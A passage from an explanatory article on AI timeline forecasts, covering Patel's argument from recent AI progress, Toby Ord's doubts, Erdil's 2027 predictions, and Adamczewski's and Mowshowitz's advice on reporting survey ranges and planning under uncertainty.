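Patel's case rests on recent progress in AI rather than on the survey's record. AI went from failing at high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, and Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly needs to know whether a new training method works. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

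The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. If AI research turns out to need that ability, Patel's date is too early, and early successes will have misled Patel as they misled researchers in the 1950s. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 will test another part of the disagreement. They include AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

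A third group would leave the median roughly where it is and widen the range. Adamczewski advises against reducing a survey to the year with a 50% chance, and would give the years for 20% and 80% instead. In 2023 the middle 70% of respondents who supplied years for HLMI put an even chance anywhere from seven to fifty years away, so a single date hides a lot of disagreement. The range still depends on which questions are included. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and used the median response, the 20%, 50% and 80% dates were 2048, 2073 and 2103, compared with a published median of 2047 from the same survey.

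Mowshowitz similarly advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that assume everything will happen in 2027 and have no fallback. Companies or governments might also deliberately slow AI development, and a correction based on past forecasts can't account for that delay.
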